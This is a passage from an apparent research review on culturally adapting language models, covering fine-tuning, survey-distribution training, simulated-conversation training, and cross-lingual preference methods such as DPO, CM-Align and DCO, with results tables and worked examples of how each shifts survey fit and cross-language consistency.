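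| Population and score | LLaMA-2-Chat | AceGPT-Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, soft score | 44.67 | 49.49 | +4.82 |
| United States, soft score | 63.90 | 54.55 | −9.35 |
| Egypt, hard score | 23.34 | 30.60 | +7.26 |
| United States, hard score | 37.40 | 29.94 | −7.46 |

The loss for Americans is about twice the gain for Egyptians on the soft score, and about equal to it on the hard score. If every user counts equally, the average soft score rises only when more than 66% of users are Egyptian, and the average hard score rises only when more than 51% are.

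AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the model lost some of its knowledge of American culture while adapting to Arabic. Such forgetting is common in fine-tuning, because training on new text changes weights that also encoded older knowledge. But the extra training could also have changed how well the model reads Arabic, how it follows instructions and how consistently it answers. AceGPT-Chat was much less consistent across wordings than GPT-3.5, and this inconsistency may explain part of the loss on American culture, though it can't explain the gain on Egyptian culture.

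Under Arabic prompts, LLaMA-2-Chat matched Americans 17.6 points better than Egyptians, while AceGPT-Chat matched them only 1.6 points better. A worse fit to Americans accounts for 70% of that change, so the smaller gap alone overstates how much the fit to Egyptians improved. The comparison covers only survey answers, so it doesn't show how the Arabic training affected task quality.

### How text in one language changes answers in others

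AceGPT-Chat's training mixed two languages and many kinds of text, so nobody can tell which part mattered. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, varied the language and the content separately. They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual model that fills gaps in text, on Farsi, Hindi, Korean or Russian text from Wikipedia, the Bible or the Quran. Sentences in one language had exact translations in the others. Other runs used English news articles from the New Yorker, Reuters and Fox News.

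The researchers then tested the model in 13 languages, most of which were not among the training languages. They used the 237 two-option WVS questions that Choenni and Shutova later used for self-alignment, and took the option to which the model assigned the higher probability as its answer.

Fine-tuning on just 2,000 sentences changed many answers. Wikipedia or news text changed 7% to 35% of them, depending on the languages involved, and scripture changed 9% to 43%. These ranges overlap so much that training at all seems to have mattered more than the content of the text. Among the news sources, Reuters, chosen as the neutral one, tended to change the most answers. The content still had some effect, since the results differed most between sources on questions about religion.

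The training language affected the model's answers less than the test language did. Only 14% of the changes in its answers were specific to one training language. After training on 10,000 sentences in one language, the model changed its answers to about half of the questions asked in Urdu but fewer than a fifth of those asked in Romanian.

Choenni and colleagues also traced the changes back to the training sentences that influenced them most. Fewer than 5% of these sentences were translations of one another. If the meaning of a Bible verse were responsible for a change, its Russian and Korean versions should both have been influential.

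Fine-tuning also changed how closely the model's answers matched survey answers, often for the worse. The next table shows the change in correlation between the model's answers in each language and the survey answers from that language's country. Each figure is an average over the four training languages, none of which appears in the table.

| Test language and country | After Bible text | After Quran text |
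|---|---|---|
| German, Germany | +0.11 | +0.18 |
| Serbian, Serbia | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| Urdu, Pakistan | −0.11 | −0.08 |
| Vietnamese, Vietnam | −0.14 | −0.15 |

Choenni and colleagues describe the effect as mostly an improvement, but they compare each of the 13 languages with all four countries, so a closer match between Tagalog answers and German respondents counts as an improvement. For a developer who wants Vietnamese answers to match those of respondents in Vietnam, the training made the results worse. All of the correlations remained low.

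Training on a single language pushed the answers in all 13 languages in the same direction, which made them more alike. Training on all four languages together kept the test languages more distinct, and the similarities between them matched those between real countries more closely. Single-language training may therefore increase cross-lingual consistency while losing real differences between populations. This is tentative because most of the analysis used the smallest mT5, which has 0.3 billion parameters, is tiny by current standards and isn't a chatbot. The study measured answers to survey questions, not task quality.

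### Ukrainian and Russian versions of one model

Results from a newer and larger model give just as little reason to expect that adapting a model to a language will give it the views of that language's speakers. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) compared four versions of Google's Gemma 3 12B: Gemma itself, two Ukrainian adaptations called Lapa and MamayLM, and a Russian adaptation called Saiga.

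Kamińska and Klynina asked about ten disputes over Russia's war against Ukraine, such as whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation and whether the Euromaidan protests were a coup organised by the United States. For each dispute, the model had to divide 100% between the internationally recognised position and the Russian state's narrative. They wrote the prompts in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and in two formats, a structured analysis and a short conversational request. This gave 240 scores. The table shows average support for the recognised position under structured prompts in Russian.

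| Model | Adapted to | Average support | Difference from Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 70% | – |
| Saiga | Russian | 78% | +8 |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian | 77.5% | +7.5 |
| Lapa | Ukrainian | 50.5% | −19.5 |

Saiga rejected the Russian state's narratives most strongly and Lapa least, which Kamińska and Klynina call a fine-tuning paradox. Comparing the two Ukrainian adaptations is more informative. They started from the same model but moved in opposite directions, so the choice of language can't have determined the outcome.

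The size of the effect depended on the prompt language. Saiga's average support for the recognised position exceeded Lapa's by 15 points in English, 19 in Ukrainian and 27.5 in Russian. A developer who tested only in English would have seen little more than half of the difference found in Russian.

Kamińska and Klynina suspect that Lapa's training text was mostly literary, cultural and everyday Ukrainian, with little political argument, while Saiga's included Russian journalism that rebuts these narratives. They did not inspect either collection. The replies suggest that the models differed more in how they evaluated evidence than in factual knowledge. On the claim that Ukraine has a Nazi regime, Lapa and Saiga listed similar facts in Russian, but Saiga called the Russian arguments propaganda and gave the recognised position 95%, while Lapa treated them as legitimate history and gave that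 position 30%.

Fine-tuning made no difference to answers about the annexation of Crimea, where the result was 75% for all four models under the structured Russian prompt. Kamińska and Klynina think extensive legal documentation in the original training data kept the answers stable.

The percentages are not very reliable. Gemma's response to the structured Russian prompt described the evidence for a distinct Ukrainian nation as significantly stronger, but gave that position 35%. Its response to the conversational prompt gave it 75%. Kamińska and Klynina ran every prompt five times and got the same numbers, but repeating a prompt at a temperature of zero doesn't test sensitivity to wording. The disputes are also largely about facts, so the results may not apply to questions about family or religion. The researchers did not measure task quality.

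### Training on survey answers

An alternative to fine-tuning on general text, which may move values unpredictably, is to train on the target answers themselves. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, using one model for all countries and naming the country in the prompt. In a typical example, the prompt is a question about how someone from Andorra would describe their interest in politics. The target is the share of Andorrans who chose each option: 15% for "very interested", 29% for "somewhat", 28% for "not very" and 28% for "not at all".

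The method reads the model's probability for each option letter as the first token of its reply and rescales them to add up to 1. Training then reduces the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the survey's distribution and the model's. If people split 60–40 and the model's probabilities are 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.31 with natural logarithms. At 55% and 45%, it falls to 0.005. The divergence is lowest when the model reproduces the disagreement within a country.

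Cao and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for seven models on 150 questions and 46 countries. They held back two groups of countries, eight in Africa and eleven with a medium GDP, and a later block of questions about politics. The next table gives the results for Llama3-8B-Instruct. The score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence (the square of the Jensen-Shannon distance), so 1 is a perfect match. In the last column, the prompt named a random country instead of the right one.

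| Test | Before training | After training | After training, random country |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, trained countries | 0.585 | 0.777 | 0.756 |
| Trained questions, new African countries | 0.650 | 0.881 | 0.826 |
| Trained questions, new medium-GDP countries | 0.657 | 0.890 | 0.833 |
| New questions, new African countries | 0.589 | 0.783 | 0.751 |
| New questions, new medium-GDP countries | 0.584 | 0.784 | 0.764 |

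New countries were easier for the model than new questions, presumably because its training data included 46 other countries' answers to the same questions. The other Llama model and both Vicuna models showed the same pattern, but the three distilled Qwen models did not. They scored about as well on new questions as on trained ones. Cao and colleagues also report improvements on a separate survey, the Pew Global Attitudes Survey.

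Most of what the models learned in training was how people in general answer surveys. Llama3-8B-Instruct's average score rose from 0.613 to 0.823 with training, and it still reached 0.786 when the prompt named a random country instead of the right one, so 82% of the gain did not depend on naming the right country. Across the seven models, this share ranged from about 47% to 90%. Naming the right country added nearly 0.06 on questions used in training but only 0.02 to 0.03 on new ones.

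Part of the gain may also come from reversing an effect of post-training. Before post-training, Llama3-8B scored 0.765 with no survey training. Post-training seems to have made the model put too much probability on single answers, and survey training then spread the probability out again.

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, reports a similar effect of post-training. Ziaei divides the standard deviation of a model's answers by that of the human answers. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as the human answers, and 0 means every simulated person answers alike. For Llama 3.1 70B, the ratio was 1.22 before post-training and 0.59 after the first stage, which trained the model on example conversations. Accuracy rose by less than a percentage point.

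Survey training did not restore the spread in Ziaei's tests. Ziaei trained Qwen 3.5 9B on 100,000 answers from individual respondents in 12 countries, each with a description of about 60 words. The training covered 15 questions, and the test covered six others. Accuracy rose from 38.4% to 52.9%, but the spread fell slightly, from 0.73 to 0.68. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have scored 52.6%, almost the same as the trained model. Because all 12 countries appeared in the training data, the test doesn't measure how the model would do on new ones.

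A bigger model that Ziaei trained on preference pairs lost the most spread for a single country. It retained 11% of the human spread for Nigeria, compared with 70% to 87% for Western, industrialised countries.

Cao and colleagues' method is better suited to preserving disagreement because it trains on whole distributions of answers. Ziaei trained on single answers and, in the main tests, took the model's most probable answer for each person. Both results provide little evidence about the advice a chatbot would give, because the models learned to predict what other people would choose. Both studies scored only survey answers, so they did not measure the effect on task quality.

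### Training on simulated conversations

Training on conversations could in principle change how a model behaves as well as what it predicts. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, based their method on the anthropological idea that people absorb their culture by imitating others, receiving instruction and working out what others intend. The method has six steps:

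1. GPT-4 rewrites generic social scenarios to fit a culture, changing the names, jobs and places. Each scenario has two characters with private goals.
2. Llama 3.1 70B plays both characters. Its instructions describe the culture in phrases such as "highly hierarchical" or "moderately secular".
3. GPT-4 judges the conversations, and the researchers discard the poor ones. This left 509 conversations, from 69 for Japan to 143 for the United Kingdom.
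4. A model labels the intent behind each turn and, where it sees one, the cultural expectation involved.
5. A smaller model trains on two tasks, which are continuing the conversation as each character and stating the intent behind a turn.
6. The researchers test the smaller model on 44 WVS questions about social values, using descriptions of 1,000 real respondents per culture.

The five cultures were China, Germany, Japan, Mexico and the United Kingdom. The researchers trained adapters with r = 4 but do not make clear whether they used one adapter for all five cultures. In the next table, a lower KL divergence means a better match with the survey, and accuracy is the share of individual answers that match.

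| Model | KL before | KL after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.601 | 0.511 | 31.6% | 39.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.632 | 0.608 | 29.8% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.608 | 0.593 | 32.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.482 | 0.488 | 44.1% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.596 | 0.552 | 32.1% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.575 | 0.532 | 32.7% | 37.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.608 | 0.603 | 32.7% | 33.7% |

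After training, six of the seven models matched the surveys better, though several only slightly. Qwen2.5 7B got a little worse but still matched them better than any of the other models. For these cultures, choosing a better starting model would have helped more than the training did.

Liu and colleagues tested which parts of the training data mattered for Llama 3.1 8B. Training on maths problems instead of the conversations lowered the KL divergence by up to 0.019, about a fifth of the full method's gain, which gives a useful estimate of the effect of irrelevant training. Training on conversations based on Wikipedia articles about the five cultures had almost no effect, which suggests that facts about a culture don't shift survey answers by themselves. Training on the dialogues alone lowered the divergence to 0.570, and training on the intent labels alone had no benefit, but training on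 both lowered it to 0.511.

They also compared their method with anthropological prompting, using 50 respondents per culture. The prompt improved the answer distribution for Llama 3.1 8B but worsened it for Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and it lowered individual accuracy for all three.

The survey test is not fully independent of the training data. The phrases that describe each culture in step 2 come partly from the Inglehart-Welzel map, which summarises WVS answers, so a little of the survey reaches the training data through the conversations. Liu and colleagues did avoid a more direct overlap when they left CultureLLM, a 2024 method that trains on value surveys, out of their comparison, partly because its training data includes their test questions.

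The conversations can also be caricatures. In one, a 35-year-old security guard in a Chinese shopping mall gives a 45-year-old tourist directions to the restroom and offers to escort him there. The intent label describes the offer as customary respect for an older person. People from each culture checked the labels in five conversations and accepted 79% of those that cited a cultural expectation, but only 61% of the German ones.

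Although all the training was in English, the six Llama and Qwen models also improved on average when Liu and colleagues translated the test into Chinese, German, Japanese and Spanish. Even Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points. But each language was paired with its own country, so the test measured how well the models matched that country's survey answers, not how much their expressed values changed with the language of the prompt. The researchers did not measure task quality.

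### Testing for drift and side effects

The drift test for cultural prompting, which names the same country in two languages, also works for fine-tuning if the developer runs it before and after training. Survey fit can't replace this test, because fit can improve while drift grows. Suppose a country's average on a ten-point question is 6, and training changes a model's local-language answer from 9 to 6 but leaves its English answer at 3. The average error halves, and the gap between the two languages falls from 6 points to 3. If the model had instead started at 3 in both languages and training had changed only the local-language answer to 6, the average error would also halve, but the gap would grow from 0 to 3 points.

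Fine-tuning also needs its own placebo test, and Liu and colleagues' maths problems are a good basis for one. For a shared model, Cao and colleagues' random-country test serves the same purpose without extra training. The test should also include populations outside the target group, because AceGPT-Chat's losses appeared there.

None of the results above measure knowledge, reasoning or general writing. Fine-tuning can make a model forget these skills through the same mechanism that makes it forget what it knows about American values. A LoRA adapter limits the number of trained weights, but this does not guarantee that the model keeps its abilities. The simplest check is to run the same benchmarks with and without the adapter, in every language the product supports. If the scores are lower with the adapter, the developer can load it only when a user asks what people in a particular country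 think, and use the original model for everything else.

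## Training on preference pairs in several languages

Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, teaching it to favour one over the other. Unlike fine-tuning, it gives the model examples to avoid as well as examples to imitate. This suits questions about values, where both responses may be fluent and factually sound and differ only in the position they take. A developer can use the method for either survey fit or cross-lingual consistency by changing only the pairs. However, most researchers who have tried it in several languages aimed to improve factual knowledge, reasoning or general helpfulness.

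### How direct preference optimization works

Each training example for direct preference optimization (DPO) contains a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l. Training starts with two copies of the same model. The reference model, π_ref, stays frozen while the other copy, π, learns. For each response, DPO computes a log-ratio:

log-ratio of y = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

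The log-ratio is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The loss depends on the difference between the two log-ratios:

margin = β × (log-ratio of y_w − log-ratio of y_l)

loss = −log σ(margin), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Suppose training has made the chosen response 22% more likely (a log-ratio of +0.2) and the rejected response 10% less likely (a log-ratio of −0.1). With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (0.2 − (−0.1)) = 0.03 and the loss is about 0.678, down from 0.693 at the start of training, when both log-ratios were 0. Because the loss falls as the margin grows, the next training step again raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one.

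This push is proportional to 1 − σ(margin), so it shrinks as the margin grows. At a margin of 3, it is about a tenth of its starting value. The log-ratios must differ by 30 to reach that margin when β is 0.1, but only by 6 when β is 0.5. A small β therefore lets the model move further from the reference before the push weakens.

DPO can make both the chosen and the rejected response less likely, because its loss depends only on the difference between their log-ratios. For example, log-ratios of −1.0 for the chosen response and −1.3 for the rejected one also give a loss of 0.678. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may take a position that nobody rated. To counter this, developers often add a term to the loss that rewards the model for making the chosen response more likely.

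The same preferences may also affect some languages more than others. Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025) point out in *CAPO* that a sentence breaks into different numbers of tokens in different languages, which changes the size of the margin between the preferred and rejected responses. They adjusted the loss to compensate and trained Llama-3.1-8B on 800 pairs, each a machine translation and a human correction of it. Compared with DPO, the adjusted loss raised the rate at which the model favoured the human version by an average of 16%, with gains in every language except English. These pairs were about translation, but pairs about values would be split into tokens in the same way. Developers should check the margins in each language, because uneven training could itself create drift.

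### How the pairs set the goal

Suppose a model sometimes answers in Arabic that adult children must look after ailing parents, and sometimes that it is their own choice. Egyptian annotators might prefer the first answer, while a procedure that selects whichever answer agrees with the model's English one might select the second. The same loss function would then make the first answer more likely if the model is trained on the annotators' preferences, and the second more likely if it is trained on the procedure's selections.

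Preference data collected for general helpfulness also steers a model toward particular cultural values, even if nobody chose them. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that preference annotations inevitably reflect the annotators' cultural backgrounds.

Survey data on local preferences must be converted into pairs before it can be used for DPO. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) explains that WVS data consists of answers on ordered scales, drawn from the distribution of a whole population, whereas DPO needs pairwise rankings. The obvious way to convert the answers exaggerates the majority view.

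Suppose 60% of a population agrees with a statement and 40% disagrees. A developer creates pairs in the same proportion, so that "agree" is the chosen response in 60% of them. The average loss is then lowest when σ(margin) = 0.6. Solving for the model's odds of agreeing gives:

new odds = reference odds × (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

If the reference model was evenly split and β is 0.1, the trained model's odds of agreeing are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so it agrees 98% of the time. It would reproduce the 60–40 split only if β were 1. Training may stop before it reaches this point, but it still pushes the model towards near-unanimity. This may partly explain why the model that Ziaei trained on preference pairs lost so much of the human spread of opinion. Cao and colleagues avoid the problem by training on the whole distribution of answers.

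A model trained on pairs built from a survey also needs testing on something other than that survey. *PLURAL* (2026) describes such a test for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained with DPO on synthetic pairs derived from survey data. The test compares the model's scenario responses with country profiles from GLOBE, a separate study of nine cultural dimensions in 62 societies. This makes it harder for a model to succeed by memorising survey answers. But GLOBE surveyed about 17,300 middle managers, so a close match would not show that the model fits the general population.

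### Pairs judged by native speakers

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) uses preferences collected directly from native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. Its dataset has 3,490 questions about culture and 31,700 responses, written by people or by nine language models. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators rated the responses from 1 to 10 by how well they met native speakers' expectations. The highest- and lowest-rated responses to each question became a preference pair.

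The researchers trained four models with DPO and tested them on 150 new questions per culture, in that culture's language. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 10 by how well it matched a human reference answer. Its scores correlated at 0.93 with those of native annotators. Average scores rose for every model in every language, though Mistral-7B gained only 0.01 in Japanese. The next table gives the scores before and after training for the category closest to values, where questions ask for subjective interpretations of things such as local customs or works of art.

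| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 8.46 → 8.53 | 6.56 → 6.82 | 6.50 → 6.60 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 4.16 → 5.90 | 3.62 → 4.43 | 3.93 → 4.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.86 → 8.76 | 5.84 → 6.40 | 5.67 → 5.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.83 → 3.90 | 2.46 → 3.36 | 3.96 → 3.90 |

Each figure is based on only 30 questions, so the smallest changes could easily be noise. The larger ones are encouraging, but they don't measure survey fit. The few annotators agreed closely with each other, but they may not represent the hundreds of millions of people who speak Arabic.

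Guo and colleagues also trained the models on a translation of UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. This serves as a control for the effect of preference training itself. In Arabic, the general pairs produced about three quarters of the native pairs' average gain, although there were about three times as many general pairs. In Chinese, they produced less than a sixth. Much of the Arabic improvement may therefore come from preference training in general, while the Chinese improvement depended much more on what native speakers preferred.

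After training, Mistral-7B's score for knowledge of Chinese cultural entities fell from 3.03 to 2.43, and Qwen2.5-7B's score for Japanese language and proverbs fell from 2.37 to 1.90. Guo and colleagues conclude that a model needs some basic knowledge of a culture before training on preferences can improve its answers. Most models improved on separate cultural tests, but not on the Arabic part of one test. The researchers also report that training did not harm the models' overall performance on general language benchmarks.

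The study doesn't test whether the model's expressed values change with the language of the prompt, because each language had its own questions. The model could therefore match Arab annotators' preferences more closely while the values it expressed in different languages grew further apart.

### Whether an opinion trained in one language spreads to others

In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) tested how far preferences learned in English spread to other languages. They took 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from English-language party manifestos and asked models to agree or disagree with each. To train a model towards the left, they chose agreement with the left-wing statements and disagreement with the right-wing ones. To train it towards the right, they did the reverse. Agreement was the chosen response half of the time,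 so a model could not succeed by agreeing more often. Each statement appeared twice, once with each order of the answer options, which gave 20,000 examples per direction.

The researchers trained Phi3.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B, then tested them on 239 political statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Both models moved in the intended direction on most of the eight policy issues, and by similar amounts in all five languages. The shift to the right was larger, since both models had started on the left. After training, the only significant difference between languages was in the right-trained Llama model's answers on the welfare state.

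The training also affected longer texts. When Weeber and colleagues asked for opinionated summaries on four issues, the left-trained models wrote the most left-leaning summaries and the right-trained models wrote the least left-leaning. But almost all the summaries leaned left, so the training that moved short answers to the right only partly carried over to longer texts.

This suggests that a developer who wants consistency can use English pairs to shift a model's expressed values in several languages at once. However, shifting them by the same amount in every language leaves any existing gap in place. If a model scores 4 in English and 5 in German, and training lowers both by 2, the scores become 2 and 3. The models in this study showed very little drift between languages before training, so the results can't show whether English pairs would remove it.

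The same transfer is a problem for a developer who wants the model's answers to match survey data. Pairs meant to make German answers more typical of Germans might also change the French ones. Weeber and colleagues trained only on English, so the size of this effect is unknown. Naming the country in each pair might limit the effect.

The effect may not be uniform across languages. Each issue had 16 to 55 test statements, so a modest difference could have gone undetected. The five languages are also all Western European, with abundant training data. In Choenni and colleagues' fine-tuning study, which included languages such as Urdu and Korean, the size of the change varied widely with the test language.

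The researchers did not measure general task quality. The share of valid answers barely changed, and the summaries remained grammatical and coherent, but those checks would not detect a loss of knowledge or reasoning ability.

### Ranking answers against an English reference

Nobody has to judge the pairs if the model's own answers in another language can rank them. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *CM-Align*, do this with English as the reference:

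1. Translate each English prompt into the other languages.
2. Sample 30 responses to the prompt in every language.
3. Find the English response that agrees most with the other English responses, and make it the reference.
4. In each language, choose the response that agrees most with the reference and reject the one that agrees least.
5. Drop prompts where all the responses agree, then train with DPO and an extra term that makes the chosen responses more likely.

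The method measures agreement differently for each type of task. For maths, two responses agree if they give the same final number. For programming, the method compares the code. For general instructions, it converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how similar the embeddings are.

The table shows the average scores before and after training without access to correct answers. The maths and programming scores are percentages of problems solved, in ten languages for maths and seven for programming. The last column is the percentage of comparisons won against GPT-3.5-turbo in seven languages, adjusted for length.

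| Model | Maths | Programming | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.8 → 65.1 | 29.4 → 47.4 | 33.6 → 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57.0 → 60.7 | 46.5 → 59.0 | 26.2 → 40.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.9 → 61.2 | 38.9 → 53.3 | 44.1 → 55.3 |

Losses in individual languages were rare and small. English maths scores fell by 0.8 points, or two questions, for both Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B also lost 1.2 points on maths in Russian, and Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.9 points on English instructions. Average scores rose even in languages not used in training, such as Bengali and German.

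These are tests of reasoning and helpfulness, and Zhang and colleagues did not report how often answers matched across languages. The method also relies on the English reference being right. On maths problems for Llama-3.2-3B, the reference was correct 91% of the time, compared with 81% for a random English response. On a question about family duty, the most common English answer is only the position the model usually takes in English, not a correct answer in the way a maths answer can be.

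Training on value questions in this way would therefore carry English-language values into other languages. Suppose 27 of a model's 30 Arabic responses say that children must look after their parents, and three say it is the children's choice. If the English reference calls it a choice, the chosen response will come from those three. Training then makes the model's rarer Arabic answer more common, even if the other 27 were closer to what Arabic speakers think. In that case, consistency would improve but survey fit in Arabic would get worse.

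Measuring agreement is another obstacle, because opinions have no final number to compare. Embeddings, which a developer would probably try first, can be similar for two essays that share a topic but reach opposite conclusions. When Zhang and colleagues used embeddings to rank maths responses, Llama-3.2-3B's average fell to 57.8%, below its score before training. For values, it would be safer to have a model label the position each response takes and have native speakers check the labels.

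### Using several languages to build the ranking

*CALM* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) samples answers to the same question in several languages and treats the most common answer as the preferred one, rather than using a fixed English reference. It rejects answers that differ from the most common one. The researchers restricted the method to questions whose answers don't depend on culture, using tests of medicine and common sense. On the common-sense test, the share of questions answered the same way across languages rose from 57.7% to 61.1% for Llama3-8B and from 50.5% to 57.3% for Mistral-7B. Accuracy rose in all six languages for both models.

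On value questions, the result of such a vote would depend on which languages the developer included. Whenever English, French, German and Spanish agreed, they would outvote Arabic and Hindi, regardless of how many people speak each language. Adding more languages from one region could change the result even if nobody's beliefs had changed. Weighting the votes by population would be fairer, but the votes would still come from a model, not the speakers.

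*Language Chain in Alignment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses Cross-lingual Ranking Preference Optimization (CRPO) to teach a model to answer well and in the user's language. CRPO keeps English preferences as a guide but ranks four responses at once. For a Korean prompt, the order from best to worst is a good Korean response, a good English one, a poor Korean one and a poor English one. The researchers translated 3,000 UltraFeedback prompts and their response pairs into each of five languages, trained three models with CRPO, and compared them with the same models after ordinary fine-tuning.

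On general instructions, Llama-3-8B trained with CRPO won between 56% and 69% of comparisons, depending on the language. With standard DPO, it won only 47% in Swahili and 37% in Bengali, so preference training had made its answers in those languages worse. CRPO did not prevent this for Llama-2-7B, which won 44% of comparisons in Swahili and 37% in Bengali. Answers in English improved in every case, though for Mistral-7B they sometimes improved less with CRPO than with standard DPO. The preference pairs rewarded general helpfulness as judged in English, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss how well a model handles cultural context.

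### Direct consistency optimization

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, train for agreement between languages without selecting a preferred response. They consider a model consistent if its direct and round-trip answers have nearly the same distribution, as measured by a statistical divergence. A round-trip answer to an English question is produced by translating the question into Arabic, having the model answer in Arabic, and translating that answer back into English.

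Training balances agreement with the round trip against a penalty for leaving the reference model. Let ρ be the reference model's distribution of direct answers in one language, and R its distribution of round-trip answers. The objective is to minimise:

KL(π ‖ ρ) − β × average of log R(y | x)

The KL divergence grows as the trained model π moves away from ρ. The second term rewards answers that are likely after a round trip, averaged over the trained model's own answers. The best possible solution has a simple form:

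π(y | x) is proportional to ρ(y | x) × R(y | x)^β

Minimising the objective directly would require new samples from the model at every training step. Liu and colleagues' direct consistency optimization (DCO) avoids this by computing the objective's solution for a set of candidate answers and training the model to match it. DCO requires parallel questions and answers, but no labels showing which answers are correct.

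Each language has its own β. A larger β moves the model's answers in that language further from their starting point, which is the reverse of β's effect in DPO. The theory requires the two languages' β values to multiply to 1, so holding one language in place makes the other move more. The next table applies the formula to a question with two possible answers, assuming perfect translation. The percentages are the model's probability of agreeing with a statement.

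| English before | Arabic before | β for English | β for Arabic | English after | Arabic after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 1 | 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 80% | 30% | 0.1 | 10 | 79% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 30% | 10 | 0.1 | under 0.1% | 33% |
| 80% | 70% | 1 | 1 | 90% | 90% |

With equal weights, the model's answers in the two languages converge somewhere between their starting points. If the English answers are held fixed instead, the Arabic answers move to the English side and the model becomes almost certain of them. This still meets the theory's definition of consistency, which allows the model to favour the same answers more strongly in one language than in the other. However, a developer who measures drift in average answers would find a gap of 21 points.

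The last row shows how training can worsen survey fit. The model's answers in the two languages were similar before training, but afterwards both are more extreme than either was. The formula multiplies the odds in one language by the odds in the other (4 × 2.33 = 9.33), so it strengthens any view they share. If 80% of Americans and 70% of Egyptians agreed with the statement, the original model would have matched both populations exactly, and training would have made the match worse for both.

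### How well direct consistency optimization works

Liu and colleagues tested nine models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on general knowledge, common sense and factual associations. They measured consistency with RankC, which compares how the model ranks the possible answers in each pair of languages. The table shows the general knowledge results after training on 12 languages together. The changes are in points, and the last two columns give the change in accuracy from DCO.

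| Model | Consistency before | Change with CALM | Change with DPO on correct answers | Change with DCO | English accuracy | Accuracy in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.6 | +4.2 | +12.3 | +10.6 | +4.0 | +9.6 |
| Gemma3-12B | 73.6 | +3.0 | +6.5 | +6.5 | +0.9 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.1 | +0.3 | +3.0 | +2.7 | +0.4 | +1.3 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 72.2 | +1.4 | +1.3 | +5.3 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
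| Llama3.1-8B | 60.9 | +3.0 | +10.1 | +9.4 | +7.5 | +7.6 |

DCO improved consistency about as much as DPO did for four of the five models, without access to the correct answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers did much less, with changes between −0.2 and +4.3 points. DPO's results suggest that if a developer makes the same position on a value question the chosen response in every language, the model's answers should converge on it. The developer would have to decide on that position, because value questions don't come with an answer key as a knowledge test does.

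DCO also improved consistency on topics outside the training data. After training on 390 questions about high-school microeconomics, Qwen2.5-14B became 10 to 11 points more consistent on anatomy, medical genetics and mathematics. A developer might therefore not need training questions on every topic where a model is inconsistent, though nobody has tested this for moral or political questions.

This training sometimes reduced accuracy. When Liu and colleagues trained models on English and one other language at a time, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on common-sense questions in English fell by 2.5 points. The losses were much larger when the other language was Swahili, in which most of their models score little above chance on the knowledge test.

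| β for English | β for Swahili | Consistency (49.4 before) | English accuracy | Swahili accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 59.2 | −4.8 | +2.3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 56.6 | slight rise | +4.2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 59.5 | −11.7 | +0.2 |

Training to keep the English answers fixed gave the best accuracy in both languages, and it changed 54% of the Swahili answers but only 19% of the English ones. This makes sense on a knowledge test, because the model is more accurate in English. The setting with the highest consistency also harmed English performance the most, so consistency alone is a poor basis for choosing the weights.

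### What would have to hold for questions about values

DCO improves accuracy because the more confident language has more influence, and on factual questions the model is more likely to be right when it is confident. For Qwen2.5-14B, the average entropy of its answers, a measure of uncertainty, was 0.41 when it was right and 0.98 when it was wrong. On value questions, a model may be more confident in English only because it had more training in English. If it agrees with a statement 95% of the time in English and 20% of the time in Arabic, DCO with equal weights moves both languages to 83% agreement. The result is closer to the English figure because the model was more confident in English, regardless of what speakers of either language think.

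The theory also assumes that translating a question into another language and back returns the same question. This is reasonable for a question about the capital of Italy, but it fails for the WVS question on casual sex, whose German and Arabic versions ask about different things. Training a model to answer both versions identically would force agreement where a difference is appropriate. Liu and colleagues caution that enforcing consistency too strictly risks erasing legitimate variation between languages and cultures.

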